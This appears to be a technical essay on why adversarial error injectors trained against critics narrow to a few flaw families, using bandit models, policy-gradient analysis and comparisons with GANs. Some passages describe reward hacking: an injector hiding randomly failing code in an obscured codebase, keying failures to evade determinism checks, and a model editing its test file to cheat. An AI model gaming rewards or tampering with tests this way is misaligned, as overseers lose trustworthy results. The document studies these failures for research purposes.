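A multi-armed bandit is a simplified decision problem in which a player faces a row of slot machines, or arms, with different average payouts and picks one in each round. It can also model an injector, with each arm standing for a flaw family, each round for one edit, and the payout for the injector's reward. The model leaves out how a language model writes an edit and includes only the distribution of edits across flaw families, which narrows in a collapse.

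### The best policy against a fixed critic

Suppose the injector picks family *i* with probability $p_i$, and edits from that family earn an average reward of $r_i$ from a critic that has stopped learning. The expected reward per edit is

$$J = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

*J* is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest $r_i$. If one family has a higher reward than all the others, *J* reaches its maximum only when every edit comes from that family. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) states the general result for bandits that a unique best action makes the best policy deterministic. *J* has no term that rewards variety, so if several families tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good.

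A real injector also sees the code or the solution step it has to alter, so the best family can differ from one function to the next. The argument then applies to each function separately, and the collection as a whole could look varied even though the injector makes only one kind of error in any given function.

A family's average reward depends on how often its edits are valid (*v*) and how often the critic misses the valid ones (*f*). APRM gives a reward of +1 for a valid error that the critic misses, 0 for one that it catches and −1 for an invalid edit, so the average is $vf - (1 - v)$. SPC differs only in giving −1 for a caught error, so its average is $2vf - 1$. The following example uses invented rates for two families.

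| | Off-by-one edits | Unjustified assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 50% |
| Missed by the critic when valid | 30% | 60% |
| Both valid and missed | 28.5% | 30% |
| Average reward with APRM's values | +0.235 | −0.20 |
| Average reward with SPC's values | −0.43 | −0.40 |

The two rewards rank the families in opposite orders. SPC's reward depends only on how often an edit is both valid and missed by the critic, which is slightly more often for unjustified assumptions than for off-by-one edits. APRM's reward also scores an invalid edit below a caught error, and unjustified assumptions are invalid ten times as often as off-by-one edits. Off-by-one edits therefore average a much higher APRM reward, even though the critic catches 70% of the valid ones. Unjustified assumptions would average only 0 even if the critic missed every valid one.

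A much smaller penalty would have the same effect. If caught errors earn 0, any penalty above about 0.03 for an invalid edit puts off-by-one edits ahead. Penalties for invalid edits favor small, safe edits, which nearly always produce a real error but often an easy one. Giving invalid edits and caught errors the same reward removes this bias. But the injector is then no longer rewarded for producing a caught error over no error, even though the critic can still learn from the caught error.

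The injector's preference may not change as the critic improves. If the critic learns to catch every off-by-one edit, the average reward for those edits under APRM's values falls to −0.05, which is still better than the −0.20 for unjustified assumptions. Switching would increase the injector's reward only if the critic missed more than 90% of the valid unjustified assumptions. Under SPC's values, the average for off-by-one edits would drop to −1, far below the average for unjustified assumptions.

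Chen and colleagues also balance SPC's training batch to contain equal numbers of invalid edits, caught errors and missed errors, which can reverse the order again. If the injector tries each family 1,000 times, it produces 550 invalid edits, 865 caught errors and 585 missed ones, so balancing makes each invalid edit count for more than each caught error. In the balanced batch, off-by-one edits average −0.28 and unjustified assumptions −0.38. But nearly four in five edits from SPC's real injector were invalid at the start, so balancing lowers the weight of invalid edits there, which helps the riskier families.

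The rates also change as the injector learns. Over SPC's two rounds, the share of valid edits rose from 21.5% to 33.6%, and the fooling rate against the original critic rose from 20.6% to 30.3%. A family that yields little reward at first might therefore yield a high reward after practice. But an injector practices mostly on the families it already uses, so it may never improve at the others.

### How a small lead grows

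Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how a policy moves toward this narrow optimum. They give each outcome, here a flaw family, an adjustable number $z_i$ called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Raising one logit makes its family more probable and all the others less so. In symbols, $\partial p_k / \partial z_i$ equals $p_i(1 - p_i)$ when *k* and *i* are the same family and $-p_k p_i$ when they differ. The effect of a logit on the expected reward is therefore

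$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_k p_k r_k = p_i (r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward and $a_i$ is the family's advantage. Gradient flow is an idealized form of training with exact averages and infinitely small steps, in which each logit changes at the rate $p_i a_i$. Since $\log(p_i/p_j)$ equals $z_i - z_j$, the ratio of two families changes as follows:

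$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy learns about a family only when it uses that family. If two families have the same positive advantage and one is twice as common, the more common one's logit rises twice as fast.

For example, suppose 40% of an injector's edits are off-by-one edits, 20% are flipped signs and 40% are edits that always fail. The first two kinds always get a reward of 1, and the third always gets 0. The average reward is 0.6, so off-by-one edits and flipped signs both have an advantage of 0.4. Each logit rises at a rate equal to the edit's share times its advantage, which is 0.16 for off-by-one edits and 0.08 for flipped signs. Off-by-one edits therefore become more common relative to flipped signs, even though both get the same reward.

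The same factor can temporarily favor a worse family. Suppose off-by-one edits have a 60% share and earn a reward of 0.3, missing preconditions have a 5% share and earn 0.5, and the remaining edits earn zero. The logit for off-by-one edits then rises almost four times as fast as the logit for missing preconditions. In the exact flow, this eventually reverses: once the zero-reward edits have nearly disappeared, the average reward exceeds 0.3 and the advantage of off-by-one edits turns negative. By then, a real injector, which learns from a limited number of samples, may have almost stopped producing missing preconditions.

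As part of a proof about softmax policy gradients, *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that when all arms have distinct rewards, the policy's probability of choosing a single arm approaches 1. Ties are harder to analyze, and they matter for injectors because many flaw families might fool a critic about equally often.

### When several families pay the same

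In Sinha and colleagues' equation, if every family earns the same reward, each family's reward equals the average, so all advantages are zero and the exact flow leaves the shares unchanged, whatever their starting values. The equation therefore doesn't support their general claim that collapse is inevitable even when the outcomes earn equal rewards.

As a family's share $p_i$ approaches 1, the average reward approaches that family's own reward, so its advantage $a_i$ shrinks toward zero and its growth slows. Their explanation in words omits this slowdown and describes a feedback loop in which the leader's update, $p_i a_i$, keeps growing with $p_i$ even if the advantage stays constant.

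The abstract also describes the log-ratio as changing in proportion to the difference in reward. That holds for a different update rule, the natural policy gradient, in which each logit changes at the rate $a_i$ without the factor $p_i$. Under that rule, the ratio between two families with the same reward would never change.

The claim holds when some edits are worse than others, but the collapse is slow. In the example with 40% failing edits, off-by-one edits start twice as common as flipped signs. Solving the equations gives a ratio of 3.2 to 1 when failing edits have dropped to 10%, and about 8 to 1 when they reach 1%. Reaching 1% takes more than eight times as long as reaching 10%. In the limit, the share of off-by-one edits approaches 100%. Stopping early would preserve much of the variety.

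Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for GRPO, which they also model as a bandit. Among equally good arms, the one with the highest starting probability eventually wins. The total share of bad arms falls in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, if the reward is always accurate, but only 1/*t* if the reward sometimes misses a good output. Their experiments, on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter model, tested how much reward error training could tolerate but did not test the prediction about equally good arms.

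Chance can also decide between equally rewarded outputs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that under a reward that only checks correctness, all distributions over correct outputs are equally good, even one that always gives the same output. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar point about problem-solving models: a verifier that accepts or rejects answers doesn't determine how a model should divide its probability among the correct ones. In both cases, the outcome depends on the details of training, such as which outputs the model happens to sample.

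With GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero. In the bandit model, a family's logit therefore changes only by the sum of its own samples' advantages. Suppose a group of eight contains four successful off-by-one edits, two successful sign flips and two failures. Every success has an advantage of about 0.58, so the advantages sum to 2.3 for off-by-one edits and 1.15 for sign flips. If the two families began with equal probability, this four-to-two split was luck. But the update makes off-by-one edits more likely, so the next group will probably contain more of them.

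Lochab and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with three correct outputs and several incorrect ones. GRPO concentrated on the correct output that was already most likely when the starting probabilities were unequal, and on an arbitrary correct output when they were equal. The policy was a softmax over a short list, so every probability was visible, but unlike a language model's outputs, the outputs in the simulation did not share weights.

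When failures become rare, most groups contain only successes and provide no signal, which slows the narrowing. An adapting critic can prevent this slowdown by catching errors that used to succeed.

Rare families also lose share because they are seldom sampled. A family with a 1% share appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. In the other groups its logit doesn't move, while the logits of successful families rise, so its share shrinks. The family can still turn up occasionally, and a success would then raise its probability, so Lochab and colleagues put it a little too strongly when they call the loss irreversible once a family's probability is far below one over the group size. In a language model, training on other families could also raise or lower the family's probability through the shared weights.

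The reward for an injector is noisier than in these models, because edits from the same family can succeed or fail. Suppose edits from every family fool the critic 30% of the time. In any one group, some families do better by luck, and the update favors them. Over many groups, each family's share of the edits drifts randomly, with no bias up or down. Once a family's share is close to zero, it changes slowly because the injector rarely tries that family.

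Differences in reward between families can also be too small to matter much. With SPC's values, unjustified assumptions succeed 30% of the time and off-by-one edits 28.5%. After 1,000 edits from each family, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, larger than the 1.5-point difference. Chance and the injector's initial mix of edits could easily decide which family it comes to prefer.

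The number of ways to produce an error also affects its starting share. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by only 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but almost all of its samples ended up at the endpoint with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. Similarly, a function with many loops and indices has many places for an off-by-one edit but perhaps only one theorem or assumption to misuse. An injector that initially picked among possible edits at random would produce far more off-by-one edits.

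Sinha and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HypoSpace, a benchmark with several valid answers to each question. Any valid answer earned a reward of 1. After GRPO training, the model's samples covered 16.0% of the valid answers in causal inference, 31.6% in reconstructing 3D shapes and 9.5% in finding Boolean expressions. The results table doesn't include the untrained model, so some of the narrowness may have existed before training. But the same model covered much more when they divided each reward by how often its answer appeared in the group, so the model's abilities were not the main limit on coverage.

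Training a model on problems with checkable answers often makes it more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to find any correct solution in many tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) attributes this to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. These updates add little to what it can solve, but they keep concentrating probability on the solutions it samples most. An injector could also narrow this way if it keeps training on functions where it already fools the critic. The comparison is inexact because the critic keeps improving, so an error that fools it now may fail later.

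### How validity checks select families

A validity check can narrow the errors a critic sees even if the injector never learns anything. In the worked example, an injector that tries both families at equal rates produces 950 valid off-by-one edits for every 500 valid unjustified assumptions, so off-by-one edits make up 66% of the errors that reach the critic. Once training starts, the injector also gets more reward from families that pass easily, which adds to the imbalance.

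A check's error rate can also depend on the family of flaw. Rad and colleagues assume one error rate for all good outputs and another for all bad ones. But a program that validates injected errors might recognize nearly every altered number and miss most unjustified claims. The injector would then earn different rewards for two families that fool the critic equally often.

APRM's oracle seems likely to favor altered numbers and signs. According to the appendix by Juneja and colleagues, the oracle tries to extract an algebraic expression from both the original step and the edited one, subtracts one from the other, and checks whether the result simplifies to zero. It also evaluates both steps at test values and looks for a difference greater than one in a million. Changing a plus to a minus usually fails both comparisons, which marks the edit as an error. The algebraic test abstains if a step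 contains no usable expression, and the numerical test abstains if it has nothing to evaluate. The appendix doesn't explain how abstentions affect the final verdict.

Another rule requires the names, numbers and operators in the two steps to overlap by between 50% and 95%, measured as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two steps combined. In a step with ten different items, an edit can replace one, two or three of them with new ones. But an edit that changes "if" to "only if" and keeps all ten has an overlap of 100%, so it fails. The rule is meant to exclude copies of the original step, but it would also exclude some purely logical errors.

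The oracle seems to skew the mix toward altered numbers and signs, but this is an inference from these rules, because Juneja and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error passes. Their examples also include a conceptual error, the late-stage mistake in the die problem. It changed the answer too, so the oracle could detect it from the numbers alone.

The finished critic missed one error that is harder for such an oracle to detect. A solver proved an inequality with Jensen's inequality, which requires a function to be concave, but the function was concave on only part of the relevant range. The conclusion was true, so comparing it with a correct proof's conclusion would show no difference. The oracle's test for failed preconditions might catch the error, but the appendix doesn't describe how a program without a language model would apply that test. If the oracle rarely accepted such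 errors, the critic would seldom train on them, even with a larger injector.

SPC's check requires the solver's success rate to fall to zero, which favors wrong values that later steps carry forward over errors that the solver notices and repairs. More attempts strengthen this effect. If the solver recovers from an error a quarter of the time, the error has a 32% chance of passing the check with four attempts but only a 1% chance with 16.

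Wei and colleagues rely on failing tests in SSR, so errors in untested code can't qualify, and neither can changes that only make a program harder to maintain. They also prompt the injector to choose reliable tests that take less than 90 seconds, which probably excludes many bugs that depend on timing or appear only after hours of use.

Researchers could measure this selection by collecting real errors, sorting them by family, and running each one through the validity check. If the check accepts 90% of calculation errors but only 15% of unjustified assumptions, it will skew the training data toward calculation errors even if the injector proposes both equally often. Comparing edits before and after the check during training would then show how much of the narrowing comes from the check and how much from the injector.

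### How a proposer can keep tuning one kind of task

When the opponent is a fixer, the reward often depends on difficulty. SSR's injector earns the most when the fixer repairs a bug in only a few of its attempts. The same idea appears in systems that train a question proposer, a model that writes problems for a solver. These rewards are meant to keep the tasks challenging as the solver improves, but they don't require the tasks to differ from one another.

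The most profitable difficulty in SSR depends on the number of attempts. A bug that the fixer has only a tiny chance of repairing will probably survive all eight attempts, and the injector then gets −0.8. If *q* is the true chance that one attempt succeeds, the injector's expected reward for a valid bug is

$$R(q) = 1 - 1.8\left[q + (1-q)^8\right]$$

The term $(1-q)^8$ is the chance that all eight attempts fail. Wei and colleagues put the peak in expected reward at a solve rate of around 20%. The formula gives a peak at about 26%, where the expected reward is 0.37, compared with 0.34 at 20%. The location of the peak depends on the number of attempts, but not on the size of the −0.8 penalty. With 16 attempts, the peak would be at about 17%, because the injector could aim for harder bugs with less risk that every attempt fails.

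Wei and colleagues describe two ways for an injector to stay at this peak while the fixer learns little. One is to add code that fails at random with the right probability and obscure the whole codebase so that the fixer can't find it. Requiring the program to behave deterministically doesn't fully prevent this. The injector could make the outcome depend pseudo-randomly on the text of the submitted code, so that each repair attempt gets a fixed result but different attempts get different ones. It could also exempt the original code so that it always passes.

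The other strategy, which they call tunnel vision, uses genuine tasks. Their example is long multiplication, where a proposer can adjust the number of digits until the solver succeeds at the desired rate, then add digits whenever the solver improves. In software, an injector could keep using one type of bug and hide it under more and more layers of confusing code. The proposer keeps earning its maximum reward while the solver practices harder and harder versions of one skill.

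A proposer can also make tasks longer, without making them more varied, by combining several and requiring the solver to complete all of them. If the solver succeeds at each task 64% of the time and the outcomes are independent, it completes all three tasks in a set of three 26% of the time. To keep the success rate near 26%, the proposer needs to combine six tasks when the solver reaches 80% on each, and thirteen when it reaches 90%.

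The argument assumes that the proposer can find a way to adjust difficulty and learn to use it, and that the solver never masters the task at every level. If a fixer learned a general method for finding one type of bug, adjusting the difficulty of that type would become useless. Practical limits also matter. For example, SSR's fixer can handle up to 131,072 tokens, which limits how much obscuring code an injector could usefully add.

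Tunnel vision is also only one of many strategies that earn the maximum reward. An injector that produced twenty types of bug, each with a solve rate of 26%, would earn the same reward. Narrowing is therefore compatible with maximum reward but not required for it, as in the bandit model when families have equal rewards. Something else has to push the injector toward one type, such as a higher starting probability for that type or a validity check that accepts some types more easily.

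The reward is different with a critic because the injector earns more the more often its errors go undetected, with no penalty if the critic always misses them. The injector could still rely on one type of bug and make it harder to see each time the critic improves. But the critic learns from the correct label even when it misses an error, while a fixer that fails every attempt gets no example of a successful repair. This strategy may therefore work less well against a critic than against a fixer.

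SSR's experiments don't clearly show tunnel vision, because the one-line bugs from the direct prompt were trivial and tunnel vision would produce bugs that stay difficult. Wei and colleagues suggest that limited training may help, because an injector can learn to write valid bugs of suitable difficulty before it learns to exploit the reward.

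## What the comparison with generative adversarial networks explains

The bandit model describes an injector trained against a fixed critic. In real training the critic keeps learning from the injector's latest errors, so each model changes the problem the other has to solve. Researchers have studied this situation most closely in generative adversarial networks (GANs).

### The generator and the discriminator

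Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a way to produce realistic data, such as images of handwritten digits. A GAN has two neural networks. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a sample *G*(*z*). The discriminator *D* takes a sample *x* and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. The two networks train on one shared objective:

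$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. Training the discriminator raises *V*, and training the generator lowers it. The objective is called minimax because the generator minimizes the highest *V* the discriminator can reach.

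For a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this into *V* gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when it reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every sample.

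This formula also means that an ideal discriminator penalizes collapse, because producing too much of one kind of image lowers that kind's score even if every image is flawless. Suppose the data contain eight equally common kinds of image and the generator produces only one of them, flawlessly. For that kind, $p_{\text{data}}$ is 1/8 and $p_g$ is 1, so the discriminator gives those images only a 1/9 probability of being real. It would give images of the seven missing kinds a probability of 1.

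The theory assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update. Training it that far takes too much computation and would make it overfit a limited dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternated the updates, with one discriminator step for each generator step. They warned that training the generator too much between discriminator updates could make it map many values of *z* to the same output.

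### Collapse and the order of play

If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator can only affect the second term of *V*, which is an average over its samples. This average is lowest when every sample is the one that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward a single point. The same argument applies to the injector's average reward in the bandit model.

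*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, relates collapse to the order in which the two networks move. In the intended game, the generator commits to a distribution first and the discriminator responds. The generator then has to vary its samples, because the discriminator could easily reject a single repeated output. If the discriminator commits first, the generator can respond with just one output. Gradient updates don't clearly favor either order, but in practice they often behave as if the discriminator had committed first.

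According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. A partially collapsed generator might produce many views of the same dog, for example. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is not the cause, according to the tutorial, though it is often blamed. GANs that approximate other divergences also collapse, and generators often cover fewer modes than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favor.

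Metz and colleagues demonstrated the problem on points in a plane. The data form eight Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. A standard GAN produces points from only one cluster at a time. When the discriminator learns to reject that cluster, the generator moves to another, and it keeps moving between clusters without ever covering all eight at once.

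Their remedy, unrolling, makes the generator's update take the discriminator's reply into account. Starting from the discriminator's current parameters $\theta_D^0 = \theta_D$, the method calculates *K* training steps in advance:

$$\theta_D^{k+1} = \theta_D^k + \eta\,\frac{d f(\theta_G, \theta_D^k)}{d\theta_D^k}$$

Here *f* is the GAN objective written in terms of the two networks' parameters, and *η* is the learning rate. The generator then minimizes $f_K(\theta_G, \theta_D) = f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)$, its loss against the discriminator as it would be *K* steps later. The actual discriminator takes only one ordinary step. With *K* = 0 this is standard GAN training, and as *K* grows it approaches the intended minimax game. The generator's gradient has two terms:

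$$\frac{d f_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

The first term improves the samples against the look-ahead discriminator. The second accounts for how that discriminator would change if the generator changed. When the generator concentrates on one point, the look-ahead discriminator lowers the score there, and the second term pushes the generator away from that point.

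With ten unrolled steps, the generator quickly covered all eight clusters. Unrolling with only the first term worked equally well as long as the discriminator kept pace with the generator. When the generator took five steps for every discriminator step, training needed five unrolled steps with both terms and ten with only the first term.

Metz and colleagues also trained GANs on images made of three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator covered about 31 combinations without unrolling and 327 with ten unrolled steps. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it covered 628 and 817. Models of ordinary size covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so in this test a weak discriminator caused most of the lost coverage.

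Unrolling would take a lot of compute for an error injector, because each look-ahead step would train a temporary copy of a critic that is itself a large language model. The second term also needs a derivative that can't be computed directly through sampled text. The first term is easier to approximate, by training the critic on the injector's latest errors before it scores the next ones.

In the ring experiment, scoring with an ensemble of the most recent past discriminators had no visible benefit, and ensembles that included earlier ones made training less stable. Metz and colleagues suspect that the generator exploited regions where the old discriminators had never trained.

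### Likenesses and differences

| | GAN | Error injector and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to a fixed opponent | The most convincing sample | The family with the highest average reward |
| Unit of judgment | One sample | One edit |
| Response when the opponent catches up | Move to another mode | Move to another family, if the injector still tries it |
| Target distribution | The training data | None |
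| Output | Usually continuous, such as pixel values | Discrete text |
| Learning signal | Gradient through the discriminator | Rewards for sampled edits |
| Starting point | Usually random weights | A pretrained language model |
| Test of validity | None apart from the discriminator | A separate check |

The first three rows explain why an injector can narrow or rotate as a GAN does. Judging one edit at a time matters because a critic gives the fiftieth off-by-one edit in a batch the same verdict as it would give the first. (Two GAN methods, minibatch discrimination and PacGAN, let the discriminator compare several samples.)

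The most important difference from a GAN is that an error injector has no target distribution. A GAN's discriminator compares generated samples with data, so how often a mode appears affects the score it gets. A critic only classifies an edit as wrong or not, and an off-by-one error is equally wrong whether it makes up 1% or 90% of the batch. An ideal critic would catch every error, so every error family would get the same reward, and the reward would not push a collapsed injector to recover.

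A critic that is still learning can indirectly discourage the injector from overusing some errors, because the critic trains on more examples of those errors and may become better at catching them. This pressure lasts only while the critic is worse at catching the neglected families of errors, and it doesn't push the injector toward the mix of errors found in real work.

Juneja and colleagues distinguish APRM from a GAN by describing APRM as a general-sum game, in which one model's gain need not equal the other's loss, whereas a GAN is a zero-sum game. But this distinction disappears for valid errors, where the critic's reward is always 1 minus twice the injector's, so their interests are directly opposed. The distinction holds only for edits that fail the validity check.

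An injector has more trouble than a GAN's generator in returning to a family of errors it has stopped using, because the two learn from different signals. A GAN's discriminator provides a gradient that indicates how to change each pixel to raise the score, and the generator can follow it toward outputs it has not yet produced. An injector learns only from the edits it samples, so once it stops flipping signs, it gets no signal that the critic has become worse at catching flipped signs. It may therefore stay with one family of errors when a GAN's generator would rotate to another.

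Policy gradients can also produce a collapse without an opponent, as Sinha and colleagues found in their grid experiment, so an injector that produces only a few families of error is not proof of GAN-like dynamics. Researchers could test for these dynamics by training a second injector against a frozen critic and comparing how each family's share of the errors changes in the two runs.

A GAN generator that starts with random weights may never learn some modes. A pretrained injector can usually write many kinds of error before it is trained against a critic, so a collapse mostly suppresses abilities it already has.

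A GAN's generator can produce nonsense that happens to fool the discriminator. The separate validity check should stop an injector from succeeding this way, but it doesn't reward variety.

### A game with two families

A small game shows when competition between an injector and a critic favors variety. The injector can use off-by-one bounds or flipped signs, and every edit is valid. It uses bounds errors with probability *p* and sign errors with probability 1 − *p*. The critic has one unit of attention, of which it gives *a* to bounds and 1 − *a* to signs. Its chance of catching an error equals the attention it gives to that family. The fooling rate is

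$$F = p(1-a) + (1-p)a$$

If the critic gives bounds errors less than half of its attention, the injector does best to use only bounds errors. If the injector uses bounds errors more than half of the time, the critic does best to give them all of its attention. The only equilibrium is for the injector to use bounds errors half of the time and for the critic to give them half of its attention. Neither can then gain by changing its strategy alone, and the fooling rate is 50%.

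The order of play matters here, as it does in a GAN. If the injector commits first and the critic replies, the fooling rate is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the injector has to mix evenly to reach 50%. If the critic commits first, its best choice is also an even split, but the injector can then reach 50% with any mix, including bounds errors alone.

Suppose the injector and the critic take turns, each making the best response to the other's last move. The critic starts with 60% of its attention on bounds.

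| Turn | Injector's errors | Critic's attention | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector replies | All signs | 60% bounds, 40% signs | 60% |
| Critic replies | All signs | All signs | 0% |
| Injector replies | All bounds | All signs | 100% |
| Critic replies | All bounds | All bounds | 0% |
| Injector replies | All signs | All bounds | 100% |

From here the cycle repeats, and only the injector's long-run average matches the equilibrium.

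Taking smaller steps does not remove the cycle. If *x* is the distance of *p* from 1/2 and *y* is the distance of *a* from 1/2, the fooling rate becomes $F = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2xy$. With infinitely small gradient steps, in which the injector raises *F* and the critic lowers it,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -2y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2x$$

These equations describe a circle around the even split. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* uses essentially the same game, with the objective *V* = *xy*, to explain why GANs can oscillate forever. If both players take larger steps at the same time, they spiral outward until one share reaches 0 or 1.

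APRM's optimizer is meant to dampen this rotation by following twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the two-family game, this correction turns the circle into an inward spiral if the steps are small enough. When Juneja and colleagues removed the correction from APRM, solver accuracy fell by 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points on three benchmarks. Rotation could explain part of the drop, but they did not track which families the injector used, and the change may have destabilized training in other ways.

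The result changes if the critic can learn both families without a trade-off. Let it catch bounds errors at rate *a* and sign errors at a separate rate *b*:

$$F = p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The critic now does best to raise both detection rates as far as possible, whatever the injector does. If both reach 90%, the fooling rate is 10% for every value of *p*, so the injector does equally well whether it mixes errors or collapses to one type. If the critic can reach 90% on bounds but only 70% on signs, the injector does best to use sign errors alone. Its fooling rate is then 30%, compared with 20% for an even mix, and the critic can't lower that rate because it already detects as many sign errors as it can.

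The pressure to mix therefore came from the critic's limited attention, and competition alone doesn't create it. Even a partial trade-off between families is enough to create it. If the critic had 1.5 units of attention and could give at most one to each family, the equilibrium would still be an even split, with 75% of each family caught.

In a GAN, a more capable discriminator better detects when one mode is too common, which strengthens the pressure toward variety. A more capable critic may weaken that pressure, because it may need to make fewer trade-offs between checks.

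The critic can still train on varied errors before it reaches its limit. Suppose it catches 30% of bounds errors and 50% of sign errors, improves only on the kind it trains on, and forgets nothing. The injector uses bounds errors until the critic catches more than half of them, then switches to sign errors, and the two catch rates rise together. This works only if the injector responds to each change in these rates and can still write both kinds of error. If the critic forgets one kind while it trains on the other, the trade-off and the cycle return.

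Real critics probably fall between the two versions of the game. A large model can presumably learn to check both loop bounds and signs. But a critic that writes a short analysis has room for only a few checks, and one that trains only on recent errors may stop catching older ones.

### Early GANs for text

Text was difficult for GANs because a generator cannot adjust a word slightly, the way it can adjust the brightness of a pixel. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided the problem by treating the generator as a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward for a finished text was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it was real. To score an unfinished text, SeqGAN completed it several times at random and averaged the discriminator's outputs. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood,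 raising the probability of each next token in real text, and then began the adversarial phase. Systems such as SPC and APRM follow a similar plan, with a critic in place of the discriminator.

Many text GANs followed, and their developers often reported only the quality of the output. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that this could be misleading. One popular test measured how probable the generated text was under a known model, with lower scores being better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a later system, LeakGAN, scored 7.04. A model trained by maximum likelihood alone scored 9.40 at the standard sampling temperature of 1, but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, even though a model repeats a single sequence at such a low temperature.

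Caccia and colleagues proposed a fairer test, the temperature sweep. They sampled each model at several temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, giving each model a curve instead of a point. The maximum-likelihood model had higher quality than the GANs trained with reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both synthetic text and news.

Weak tuning of the GANs doesn't explain this result. Caccia and colleagues built their own text GAN from several published improvements and ran 300 trials to tune it, six times as many as they ran for the maximum-likelihood model. Its entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best versions had low learning rates and long pretraining, so they probably stayed close to the maximum-likelihood solution. Most official implementations of earlier text GANs were prone to extreme mode collapse.

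The same test would be useful for injectors because a fooling rate doesn't measure variety. Suppose a trained injector fools the critic with 30% of its valid edits and has three effective families. If the untrained model also reaches 30% at a lower temperature, but with five effective families, then reinforcement learning has no advantage over lowering the temperature.

Text GANs improved somewhat after this. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) introduced ScratchGAN, which did slightly better than a maximum-likelihood model on one measure of quality and diversity. Another measure suggested that the maximum-likelihood model's samples were still more diverse.

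### Adversarial training with pretrained models

Adversarial training has worked better with large pretrained models. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers alone. A discriminator learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's, and GRPO trained the student using the discriminator's score as the reward. This method beat ordinary training on the same answers in all 20 comparisons, across five students and four test sets.

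Updating the discriminator was essential. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With continued updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Both models also needed a warm-up phase, because a discriminator that can easily tell the two sources apart gives the student little useful feedback.

Stable training does not guarantee variety. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, the adversarial student concentrated on part of the teacher's distribution, while a student trained by ordinary imitation spread probability over all of it. The adversarial student was a single bell curve and could not match a teacher with several peaks, so its shape forced part of the narrowing. Chi and colleagues consider this concentration helpful for imitation, but an injector that behaved the same way would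 leave out families of errors.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a discriminator with an outside check, which brings their system closer to an error injector. In one experiment, the model repaired buggy Python programs. Its reward was zero if the repair failed the tests, and otherwise it was the discriminator's probability that a person had written the repair. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human ones. A model rewarded only for passing the tests tended to rewrite programs from scratch.

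Their story-writing experiment measured variety directly. When the model was rewarded only for writing stories that a language model judged better than human ones, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the distribution of tone and other features much closer to the human one. The discriminator compared short descriptions of plot and style because, when it compared full stories, it relied on length and the model's outputs swung between long and short.

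Another experiment shows how a discriminator can penalize an output for being too common. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as the model's work. Models trained without the discriminator, even with a KL penalty, cheated more than 96% of the time.

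The final cheating rate was about 1%, although 10% of the example solutions cheated. A model that matched the examples exactly would have kept the rate near 10%, so this model had largely dropped a rare mode of its target distribution. That loss was welcome here, but an injector trained to match a collection of real errors could lose a rare family of errors in the same way.

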